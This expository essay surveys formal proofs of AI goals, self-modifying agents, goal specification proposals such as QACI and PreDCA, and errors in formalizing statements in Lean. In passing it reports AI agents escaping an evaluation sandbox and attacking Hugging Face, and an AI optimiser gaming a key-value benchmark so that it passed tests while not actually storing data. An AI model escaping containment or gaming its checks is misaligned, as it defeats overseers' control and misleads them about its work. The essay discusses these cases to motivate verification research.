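# Provable guarantees for AI goals and decision theory for self-modifying agents

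## What a proof about an AI would have to connect

A provable guarantee about an AI's goals is a mathematical proof that a program will pursue a specified goal, or that it will keep that goal when it changes its own code. The idea comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program or chip meets its written requirements, whereas testing only checks a sample of its behaviour. Much of the theory for programs that change themselves comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI systems more capable than people. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought that the reliable pursuit of a given goal offered more problems that researchers could already work on than either choosing good goals or making agents tolerate their programmers'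 mistakes.

### Proofs and agents

A formal language is a set of symbols with exact rules for which strings count as sentences. A formal system adds axioms, which are sentences accepted without proof, and rules for deriving new sentences from old ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, and the last sentence is a theorem. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a small program called a proof checker, or kernel, can check one mechanically, line by line.

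A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property, but Kang and Kim (2026) explain in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* that consistency is enough for one important kind of claim, such as the claim that a program never does some forbidden thing. If that claim were false, the program would do the forbidden thing in some run of finite length. A system with basic arithmetic can prove the result of any finite calculation, including that run, so if it had also proved the claim, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore proves no false claims of this kind. We have to assume that the system is consistent, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

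An agent is a program that receives observations and chooses actions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better, and a policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after any observations it might receive. In the simplest case, the agent knows the utility of each action's outcome and picks the action with the highest utility. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare this agent to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and never has to think about his own brain. A real AI system runs on a computer inside the world it acts on, so its actions can also affect its own code. Self-modification means rewriting that code. A successor is any agent that another agent builds, including a modified version of itself.

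A toy problem with two memory registers is small enough to follow all the way through. Both registers start at 0. The agent's goal is to make them hold numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Success pays 20, leaving both registers untouched pays 0, and any other change costs 1,000:

$$U(x,y)=\begin{cases}20 & \text{if } x+y=8 \text{ and } xy=12\\ 0 & \text{if } x=y=0\\ -1000 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

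The answer is 2 and 6, in either order. An agent whose chosen pair is right with probability *p* expects 20*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), which is above zero only if *p* is more than about 98 per cent. An agent with only a hunch should therefore leave the registers alone, but it has a reason to act if it can prove from the axioms of arithmetic that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12.

Now suppose the program waits for a start signal that may never arrive, and then writes both registers in a single step. Watching it wait for a year does not prove that it will never write 3 and 5. Kang and Kim describe how a finite proof can do so. The prover looks for an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step of the program preserves, and that excludes the forbidden result. Here the invariant could be "the registers hold 0 and 0, or 2 and 6". It holds at the start. A waiting step changes nothing, and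 the writing step puts in 2 and 6. Neither pair costs 1,000. These checks cover every run, however long, because each one concerns a single state or a single step.

Passing tests shows only that a system behaved as intended in the cases tested. Kang and Kim give the example of the July 2026 breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped an evaluation sandbox that the company had tested and validated, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered. A proof that no escape existed would have ruled out untested routes too, but only for the sandbox as described.

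### The chain from intention to outcome

That last condition applies to every proof about a machine. Someone who wants something from a system writes a specification, a statement in a formal language of what the system must do or what goal it must pursue. They then prove a theorem that the program meets the specification in a world model, the mathematical description of the environment. A checker accepts the proof, a compiler turns the program's source code into machine instructions, and a chip executes them, with some effect on the world.

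| Link | Question in the register example | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | Does the formula describe the result the person wanted? | Human judgement |
| Specification to theorem | Does every run in the world model score 0 or 20? | Proof |
| Theorem to checked proof | Does the checker accept only real proofs? | Proof in part, plus trust in whatever runs the checker |
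| Source code to compiled code | Do the machine instructions still write 2 and 6? | Proof if someone has verified the compiler, testing if not |
| Compiled code to hardware | Does this chip carry out the instructions? | Proof for the design, measurement for the chip |
| Hardware to physical outcome | Does anything outside the model disturb the result? | Observation |

The middle of the chain is mostly mathematical, but the two ends are empirical. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls these ends the requirement gap, between what people want and what they wrote down, and the model gap, between the environment as modelled and the environment as it is. A sound proof shows that the program meets its written requirements in every case the model allows. Even this guarantee depends on the trusted computing base, the software and hardware that the proof does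 not cover but that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

Krentsel and colleagues' main example shows both gaps at once. An AI optimiser had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. It reported about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The benchmark generated its values from a predictable sequence, so the optimiser kept only the seed and recomputed each value on demand instead of storing it. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its users put in it, or modelled users whose data is unpredictable. Krentsel and colleagues point out that a machine-checked proof would have repaired neither omission.

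The registers raise a similar problem. Suppose each one holds eight bits, so that its arithmetic wraps round at 256. Then 66 and 198 also pass, because the machine stores their sum, 264, as 8 and their product, 13,068, as 12. A proof over the ordinary whole numbers that only 2 and 6 will do is correct, but it does not describe this machine. If the machine computes the score with its own arithmetic, an agent can collect its 20 points for a pair that nobody had in mind.

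Physical side effects are harder to list in advance. Soares and Fallenstein recount an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects candidate designs, to make an oscillator from real circuitry. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board with only the features that seemed relevant would have left out radio waves, so a theorem about that simulation would not have covered them.

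Both gaps can be closed when the question is narrow enough. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an 8-bit adder that only has to output the sum of its inputs modulo 256 under fixed rules of Boolean logic. The requirement fits in one line, and the model contains every possible pair of inputs. The guarantee does not cover timing, power draw or behaviour at high temperature, each of which would need its own requirement and a larger model. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can certify in general that either gap is closed for open systems in a changing world, because evidence about what a model leaves out has to come from outside the model. This seems right, and it matters more for an AI with wide-ranging goals than for an adder, because such an agent searches for possibilities its designers did not model.

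### Why proof appeals for repeated self-modification

Given so many conditions, it may seem odd to put proof at the centre of anything. The original reason has to do with repetition. Suppose an agent rewrites itself a million times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goal. The probability that all of them succeed is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.37.$$

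If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of getting through ten million rewrites without one is about 1 in 22,000. To keep a 99 per cent chance of success over the first million, the risk per rewrite would have to be about one in a hundred million. Establishing a rate that low by testing would take roughly 300 million trials without a failure, and those trials would have to be representative of rewrites that a later, more capable version of the agent has yet to invent.

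In a September 2005 mailing-list message, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that the critical property of a proof is that extra steps add no independent chance of failure. A proof isn't certain, because its axioms might be inconsistent, but if they are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps deserves as much trust as one of ten. He was thinking of computer chips. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided, but engineers could choose the intermediate results and get a proof that a machine then verified. He hoped an AI could do the same for its own rewrites once its deductive skill matched a human mathematician's.

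Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the axioms, the specification and the world model are all correct. If the agent accepts only rewrites with a correct proof that they preserve the goal, the chance that the first rewrite is good is at least 90 per cent, and so is the chance that a million successive rewrites are all good. The remaining risk is mostly in those few shared assumptions, which people can examine before the agent starts. A little risk still accumulates with each rewrite, because the hardware could make an error whenever it runs the checker.

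The 37 per cent figure assumes that failures are independent, which critics of the argument dispute. A flaw in how an agent judges rewrites is either in its design or not, so a long run of good rewrites is some evidence that the next will be good too. Later versions might also find and repair earlier mistakes. The usual reply is that a bug in the part of the agent that recognises bugs may well prevent its own detection, and that an agent whose goal has drifted has no reason to return to the old one. This reply is strong, but it covers only one sort of flaw and does not justify the 37 per cent calculation in general.

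A probabilistic guarantee could also keep risk from accumulating across rewrites. Suppose the agent's soundness has a score between 0 and 1, where 0 is an irreversible catastrophe. If every rewrite keeps the expected score at least as high as before, the expected score after any number of rewrites is at least the starting score. Since the score never exceeds 1, the probability of having avoided catastrophe is also at least the starting score. An agent that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of never reaching catastrophe, even if each step is partly random. But nobody has supplied a way to measure such a score, or grounds for believing that the expectation would hold for rewrites unlike any seen before. The compounding argument is therefore a good reason to think that the risk per rewrite must not accumulate, but a weaker reason to think that only formal proof can prevent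 it.

Yudkowsky's hope about deductive skill seems more realistic than it did in 2005. By October 2026 OpenAI had published more than seven hundred AI-written mathematical manuscripts, and Kang and Kim note that many have versions for the proof checker Lean. Lack of mathematical ability is no longer the obvious obstacle. But an agent that requires proofs about successors that reason as it does still runs into Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability.

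### What "provable" was supposed to mean

Cryptographers had already had the same confusion over the word. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (October 2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, draws on their experience. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that an efficient way to break his encryption system would also yield an efficient way to factor a large number. People called the system provably secure, but the theorem showed only that it was secure if factoring is hard, which no one had proved. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that the system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing, which the formal requirements had not covered. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages returned after failed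 attempts. Other attackers have measured the power a computer draws, or the radiation it gives off, while it handles secret keys.

In all of these cases the mathematics was correct and the problem was at one end of the chain or the other. In Muehlhauser's remaining example, the proof itself contained a mistake that no one had noticed. Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme called OMS in 2007 with a four-page proof of security, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. Such mistakes are common in ordinary mathematics, where they usually do little harm. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, a collection of anecdotes on the subject, reports the mathematician Ralph Boas's remark that most new results reaching *Mathematical Reviews* were true although perhaps half the proofs were wrong. Mistakes are more dangerous in security because attackers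 look for the exceptions. A proof checker would guard against the kind of mistake in the OMS paper, but it would not have prevented Bleichenbacher's attack, which relied on error messages.

Muehlhauser concluded that no AI could be "provably friendly" in the strongest sense, because nobody can be fully certain that the formal specification captures what we care about or that the reasoning is free of errors. "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's word for an advanced AI that is good for people. Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably friendly" for this reason, although a reader later found that Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" in 2008. Muehlhauser guessed that Yudkowsky meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in the AI, and not proofs about its behaviour in the physical world.

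MIRI claimed "If we prove it correct, it might work", and made the much bolder claim that without a proof it definitely would not. The essay offers no argument for the bolder claim. The compounding argument comes closest, but it does not show that an unproven system would definitely fail. The programme was otherwise modest. Muehlhauser did not expect anyone to verify an entire AI, and suggested that proofs might cover only a top layer of control. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification crucial but left it out of their agenda because an active field was already working on it. They wanted an exact account of the problem an advanced agent is supposed to solve. They also wanted an account of why a given practical system should be expected to solve it, but said this would have to wait until such systems existed.

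Later writers have expected more from proof. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro called it "humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGIs" (AGI is AI with general abilities at or above the human level), because no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. That is true of the mathematical links. They also hold that physical, digital and even social systems can be modelled precisely, which is an empirical claim with much better support for an adder than for a society. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, defines a guarantee as always relative to a world model and a safety specification, with a verifier to establish it. Muehlhauser expected the specification to be the hardest of these parts. He thought it would be much harder to state what it means for an AI to be friendly than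 what it means for a code to be secure, because the former requires a good deal of philosophy, and people are notoriously bad at philosophy.

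## Writing an AI's goal in a formal language

Proving that an AI pursues a goal requires writing the goal as a mathematical object. The object's type, meaning its inputs and outputs, limits which goals it can express. The table shows the main options for the register example.

| Kind of goal | Type | In the register example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on outcomes | Outcome → yes or no | $x+y=8$ and $xy=12$ | How bad each failure is |
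| Utility over observations | Sequence of observations → number | 20 if a display reads "pass" | Whether the display is right |
| Utility over model states | State of the world model → number | The function $U(x,y)$ | What *x* and *y* refer to |
| Constraint on actions | Past events and next action → allowed or forbidden | Never write a pair without a proof | What to achieve |
| Indirect definition | Facts about people and the world → a goal of another type | The scores the programmer would give after careful thought | Whether the procedure finds the right person and reads them correctly |

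A yes-or-no condition treats all failures alike. Registers left at 0 and registers holding 3 and 5 both fail it, although the utility function penalises only 3 and 5, by 1,000. An agent that maximises its chance of meeting the condition should act on a guess with a one per cent chance of being right, even though the penalty makes that a bad gamble.

An advantage of defining utility over observations is that the agent's possible inputs stay the same however much its picture of the world changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, works this way and maximises the values in a reward channel. But an agent that can write to the display can collect its 20 points while both registers are still at 0. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) rejects the approach for this reason. The people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment,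 and a reward signal is only a proxy for that.

Constraints on actions suit agents that work inside an organisation. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions an AI agent may take without asking. An action belongs to it only if it fits the task, rests on admissible evidence, uses a permitted method and has the right authority. In their example, an agent may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than 200, and otherwise has to ask. The constraint has to take whole sequences of actions as input, because an employer may let someone draft payment instructions and also let them approve payments, but forbid them to do both in one workflow. An agent that does nothing usually breaks no rule, so a constraint also has to be paired with another type of goal.

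### What the symbols refer to

A utility over model states, $U(x,y)$, concerns two variables in a model, although it seems the natural choice for a goal about the registers themselves rather than a display. A theorem about it holds equally for the registers on the desk, a simulation of them, and any other pair of counters that follows the same rules. If the owner wants the 2 in the left-hand register, renaming *x* "left" does not help, because "left" is then just another name for a variable. The reference problem is that a formula names parts of a model, and something outside the formula has to connect those parts to the world.

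Linking a variable to a register is fairly easy because engineers built the chip and wrote its description together, so they can trace the variable to a place in memory. Nobody has a comparable description that connects "person" or "diamond" to arrangements of matter. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, a strategy statement from the AI alignment group Orthogonal, calls diamond-maximising a harder problem than alignment because maximising diamonds requires a definition of diamonds that still works if our physics turns out to be wrong.

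An agent that learns will sometimes replace its model, and then even a definition that used to work can stop working. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the set of things a model says exist. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to a quantum model that may contain no atoms as basic objects. Its utility function takes atoms as input, so it now has nothing to evaluate. (Whether the agent would want to keep its old goal is a separate matter.)

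De Blanc's remedy is to translate new states into old ones. If $U$ gives a utility to each state of the old model $O_0$, and $\phi$ maps each state of the new model $O_1$ to a state of $O_0$, or to a probability distribution over such states, then the agent can evaluate a new state by translating it first:

$$O_1 \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } O_0 \xrightarrow{\ U\ } \mathbb{R}$$

To find $\phi$, he looks for a translation under which the two models make nearly the same predictions. Let $T^a$ be the table of probabilities for where action $a$ leads from each state, and $A$ the table of what the agent sees in each state. With a second map $\phi^{-1}$ going from old states to new ones, he wants

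$$\phi^{-1}\,T_0^{a}\,\phi \approx T_1^{a} \quad\text{and}\quad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1,$$

and the same with the models exchanged. In words, translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

He tried this on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of what it believes is a corridor of four squares. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. As one would hope, the agent still heads for the right-hand end.

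This case is easy because the agent has a sensor reading that occurs only at the goal. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would give utility 1 to the second square of the new corridor and about 0.5 to the middle one. That is reasonable if the programmer meant "one step from the left end". If the programmer meant "a third of the way along", the right place falls between two squares of the new corridor. Neither model contains the information needed to tell which description the programmer meant. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

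Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, proposes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that the programmer fix one ontology for the goal and that every hypothesis about the world include its own translation into that ontology. The agent can then learn new physics without changing its utility function. But an ontology also restricts what the agent can expect to observe, and Kosoy asks why the real world should agree with an ontology that reflects what the agent values. She has found ontologies that avoid this restriction, although they do not determine which translation is right for "person". *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, lets the ontology of physical states vary between hypotheses but keeps computation fixed, since the theory determines which programs a given universe is running.

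### Goals defined by a procedure

A more basic objection to writing out a utility function for human values is that no single function could capture them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches this conclusion by tracing values to many separate mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. Kosoy answers this kind of objection by comparing values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though it is not perfectly well defined, because it is unclear which particles belong to the sun. In her view, asking whether an AI is good or safe already treats people as having more or less well-defined values. I think her argument shows that a utility function may be a useful approximation, but it does not show that anyone could write one down. Three ambitious proposals instead define the goal as the output of a procedure.

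#### Question-answer counterfactual intervals

In Tamsin Leake's proposal, QACI, a computer stores a question as a file, and a person later stores an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the file had held a different question. Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* gives the full formalization. Its inputs are the question file, two large collections of data that help identify our world, a set of possible actions, and a probability distribution over all universes that a quantum computer could simulate.

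For each candidate universe, the procedure searches for the question file using pairs of programs. One program splits a state of the world into the file and everything else. The other puts a different file of the same length into an otherwise unchanged world. The procedure gives more weight to pairs that are simple and fast, and to pairs whose altered world shares more of its past with the original. It then inserts a new question, such as a request for a good scoring of actions, and searches the future of the altered world for an answer. The answer must carry a signature computed from its own text and the question, so stray data is unlikely to pass as an answer. The procedure reads the answer as a formula that gives every action a score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores across universes. The AI then takes one action that it expects to score well.

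No computer could carry out this calculation, so the AI has to make good guesses about its result. Leake and Persson also need the person to answer well and the simplest search programs to find the intended file. This last assumption is the most doubtful. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* concedes that the extraction program would return "garbage" in most other worlds, and expresses hope that the rare successes will outweigh the noise. However, the failures might not be random. Leake and Persson worry that an adversary could create copies of the file to capture the search, so they favour the copies closest in time. Even if everything works, the proposal gives the AI's power to whoever answers the question. Orthogonal accepts this because it wants that person's values to guide the AI.

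#### PreDCA

Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA (precursor detection, classification and assistance), takes as inputs the AI's own program and a prior, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses about physics and about what programs output. It does not require anyone to answer a question. Soto (2022) explains in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* that the AI first works out which programs each hypothetical universe is running. A universe runs a program if a different output from that program would have changed the universe's physical history.

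The AI then looks for programs that behave like agents. For a program $G$ and a utility function $U$, Kosoy measures how rarely a random policy $\pi$ does at least as well:

$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\pi)\ge U(G)\,\big]$$

She subtracts the number of bits needed to describe $U$, and the utility function with the highest net score is the best guess at what $G$ wants. In Soto's example, Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. "Pick red things" explains this more naturally than a list of the four items in order. Suppose half of a very large basket is red and Alice makes forty picks, all red. A random picker would do as well with probability $2^{-40}$, so "pick red things" scores 40 bits, and it presumably takes fewer than 40 bits to describe. The exact list of her picks scores higher, but it takes about as many bits to describe as it scores,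 so its net score is close to zero.

Next the AI finds its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. They include the person who switched it on, but also a cat that could have chewed through the power cable and aliens that could have invaded long ago. To pick out the user, the AI looks for a precursor with a close, fast causal connection to it, perhaps using a rough model of what a human is. It then infers the user's utility function and maximises it. The AI bases this inference only on the user's behaviour before it started, so it has no incentive to change the user's preferences. In a later version, first called Physicalist Superimitation and then Computational Superimitation, the AI also discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one.

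Soto lists the conditions for this to work. For instance, the measure of agency must give common-sense answers about real people, and fixing on the values of people alive now must not block later moral progress. I think Kosoy raises a more serious problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. An observer could presumably infer a utility function exactly only from a perfect agent, and nobody can improve on a perfect agent. With real people, the errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more competently. Even a perfect agent's utility function is harder to infer than it looked. Kosoy conjectured that an AIXI agent's behaviour determines its utility function up to small differences, but later noted that the conjecture is false as stated.

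#### MetaEthical.AI

In *formal metaethics and metasemantics for AI alignment*, June Ku assumes unlimited computing power and complete causal models of the world and the adult human brains in it. Her program takes these models as input and returns a utility function. For each brain, it first selects a decision algorithm (an abstract description in terms of beliefs and preferences) whose structure matches the brain's causal processes. It favours algorithms that compress the brain's behaviour well and make the person coherent and rational.

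The program next assigns meanings to the brain's concepts. Sense data refer to their own occurrence, and all other concepts refer to the world through logical and causal combinations of sense data. Finally, the program considers how the person's values might develop, and gives more weight to developments that better satisfy the person's own standards for deciding what to value. Ku wrote all of this as code, with automated tests for about 42 per cent of the procedures. She says that the only part no computer could calculate is a measure of complexity, and that an approximation could replace it.

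Commenters objected that Ku's assumptions make the program unworkable in practice, as they do for AIXI, although it may still be useful as a description of an ideal. Another worry is that an error in the philosophical theory would become an error in the AI's goal. Ku replies in *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* that we could check whether our concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program. But the check would use her theory of meaning to determine what our concept is, so it could miss an error in that theory.

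Leake, Kosoy and Ku all rely on simplicity to solve the reference problem. QACI uses simple programs to find the file, PreDCA uses simple utility functions to explain the user, and MetaEthical.AI describes the brain with the algorithm that best compresses behaviour. Simplicity works well as a guide in science, where a wrong theory eventually makes a wrong prediction. But a wrong account of what someone values can predict all their past behaviour correctly, and its error may appear only when a powerful AI acts on it.

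### Errors between the informal and the formal statement

Even someone who accepted one of these proposals would have to check that its formulas express what its authors meant. A very small slip can change a goal. Suppose the programmer of the registers works in natural numbers, the whole numbers from 0 up. Lean and some other systems define subtraction there so that it never goes below zero: 8 − 5 is 3, but 8 − 13 is 0. The programmer writes "the sum is 8" as

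$$8-(x+y)=0.$$

For ordinary integers this is the same as $x+y=8$. For natural numbers, any sum of 8 or more satisfies it. If the programmer writes the other condition correctly, as $xy=12$, the possible pairs are 3 and 4, 2 and 6, and 1 and 12. The formula rejects 3 and 4, whose sum is 7, and accepts 2 and 6. It also accepts 1 and 12, which has a utility of −1,000 under the original utility function. An agent that chose at random between the two accepted pairs would have an expected utility of −490, and it could have a valid proof that its choice meets the specification.

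In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made the same error with the version of Goldbach's conjecture that says every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. Instead of requiring the sum to equal the target, he required the sum minus the target to be zero, using subtraction that stops at zero. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every target, because 6 − 20 is 0 just as 6 − 6 is. The proof passed all six kernel checks in a Lean validation service, correctly, because it does prove the statement he submitted. When he recalculated with ordinary integers, 3 and 3 gave the wrong sum for 999,997 of 999,998 targets. Using several checkers protects against a bug in one of them, but not against a formal statement that differs from the intended one.

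Mismatches also arise without intent to mislead. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. The theorem checked in Lean is correct, but the argument in Lean is not always the one in the written proof. For example, a lemma in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives of its input, while the closest lemma in Lean needs five and is therefore weaker. An estimate of a pressure term also differs in form and proof.

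They trace such differences to the way AI systems translate proofs. The AI revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the code proves the stated theorem. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge-1$, based on the false factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which presents a system for translating geometry proofs step by step, argues for more faithful translation because it reveals gaps in an argument that automation might otherwise hide.

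For a guarantee about an AI, a different route to the same theorem does little harm, but people must get the final statement and every definition it uses right. Another of Bastounis and colleagues' examples is more worrying in this respect. It defines *n* as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean accepts the definition, treats *n* as 0 and proves things about it. Suppose a specification numbers an agent's actions and requires the lowest-numbered safe one. If no action is safe, the same function returns 0, so the specification requires action 0, whatever it is, and a proof that the agent always meets the specification remains valid.

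Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can decide in general whether definitions of this sort refer to anything, even with help from a machine that could tell whether any given program ever stops. No translator can therefore be right about every possible text. The result is less of an obstacle for a single specification, because its author can require a separate proof that at least one safe action exists.

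Ordinary translation errors are common enough to matter more in practice. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), 29.5 per cent of an AI agent's translations of mathematical statements passed Lean but failed a test of meaning by two AI judges. Human reviewers confirmed real errors in most of these failures, amounting to 23.8 per cent of all the translations. Feedback from Lean helped the agent produce more translations that Lean accepted, but nearly half of the additional ones failed the test of meaning. Better models may be making fewer of these errors. For two of the systems in the study, only 4 of 54 rejected translations contained real errors. Larger projects have had worse results. In 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, mostly using other AIs to check the meaning. Meta counted 56 per cent of the target statements in one book as done, but a Lean user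 quoted by Bastounis and colleagues went through that book and could not find a statement without a fatal error.

An easy way to catch such mistakes is to evaluate the formal statement on cases where everyone already knows the answer. Trying the pair 1 and 12 reveals the mistake in the register formula, and trying the target 20 reveals the one in Karazoupis's. This is still testing, so it depends on someone thinking of the right case. A person can list every pair with product 12 to check the register formula, but nobody has an agreed list of right answers for a formula meant to capture what people value.

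## What a theorem about an agent can say

Specifying an agent's goal formally leaves open what to prove about the agent. A theorem can concern the agent's code, its decisions given its beliefs, or the outcomes of its actions in a world model.

For the registers, a theorem about the code could be that the program never writes a pair unless the proof checker has accepted a proof that the pair meets the goal. If □ means "at every step of every run", this is

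$$\Box\big(\text{write}(x,y)\rightarrow \text{accepted}(x+y=8 \text{ and } xy=12)\big).$$

To prove it, someone has to show that only a few lines of the program can reach the write instruction, and that those lines call the checker first. The pairs can come from a neural network that nobody understands, because the program discards any pair without an accepted proof. The theorem rules out guessing and, if the checker is sound, writing 3 and 5. It does not rule out an agent that never writes anything, or one that writes 66 and 198 because its formula uses eight-bit arithmetic.

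A theorem about decisions connects what the agent intends with what it believes:

$$\Box\big(\text{intends to write}(x,y)\rightarrow \text{believes}(x+y=8 \text{ and } xy=12)\big).$$

The theorem rules out an agent that believes 3 × 5 is 15 and writes 3 and 5 anyway, but it doesn't rule out one that writes them while believing, because of a faulty multiplication routine, that 3 × 5 is 12.

A theorem about outcomes has to describe the agent's surroundings too. If $W$ is a world model that contains the agent, the registers and a small chance of memory errors, the theorem might be

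$$\Pr\nolimits_W(\text{the registers end at 2 and 6, in either order})\ge 0.999.$$

This rules out the idle agent, which would never reach the required state, and any multiplication fault that spoils more than one run in a thousand. Now suppose that $W$ leaves out another program on the same computer that can overwrite the registers. The registers can then end up holding 3 and 5 even though the theorem is still correct.

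People mostly care about outcomes, but theorems about outcomes need the most assumptions. A theorem about decisions leads to one about outcomes only if the agent's beliefs are true and its intended actions take effect.

### Checking an agent's decisions

Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues prove theorems about the decisions of belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that keep explicit lists of their beliefs, goals and adopted plans, and choose actions by rules that refer to those lists. They argue that a designer can guarantee that a robot never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, although nobody can guarantee what the robot will achieve in the physical world.

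Their main tool is a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, looking for one that violates a given property. If it finds a violation, it reports the steps that led there. If it finishes without finding one, the property holds. Fisher and Dennis's checker runs the agent's actual code and, whenever the agent takes in information, tries every combination of what the agent's sensors could report. If a register agent can learn whether the start signal has arrived and whether a pair has a proof, the checker has four combinations to follow at each step. With twenty such yes-or-no facts, it has more than a million.

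One of their case studies was a vehicle platoon, a line of cars or lorries that follow each other closely under automatic control. A vehicle with the goal of joining must ask the leader, wait for agreement while the others open a gap, and only then change lane. The team showed that a vehicle with this goal never starts to change lane before it believes the leader has agreed. Searching the agent code of several vehicles at once would have taken too long, so they checked the timing and coordination of the whole platoon in a simpler model. The lane-change result covers only the vehicle's choice, so if a forged message made the vehicle believe the leader had agreed, it might still move into a gap that did not exist.

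The method also needs beliefs that a checker can read. These agents store each belief as an entry in a list, but a neural network has no such list. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro judged the inner workings of language models too messy to verify easily. They expected that networks would discover useful algorithms, and that other AI tools would extract those algorithms and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs.

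### Guarantees about outcomes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, is a programme for proving theorems about outcomes. Besides a world model and a safety specification, it calls for a verifier that produces a certificate other people can audit. The guarantee is quantitative, so a typical certificate would establish a bound such as

$$\Pr\nolimits_W(\text{the AI's actions violate the specification})\le\varepsilon.$$

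For the registers, the specification could forbid every state worth −1,000, and ε could be one in a million. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, adopted the approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme focuses on bounded problems, such as balancing an electricity grid, for which engineers already have good models.

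Tegmark and Omohundro's version relies on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. They would build this check into hardware, so that a chip, a drone or a DNA synthesiser carries out only instructions that come with a valid proof. An AI could write the code and the proof but not the checker. In 2023 they thought the two hardest steps were writing code to meet a specification and proving that it did. AI systems have since become much better at finding proofs, so the specification and the world model now look harder.

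Verification in AI safety can also include evidence short of proof. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, defines it as qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification.

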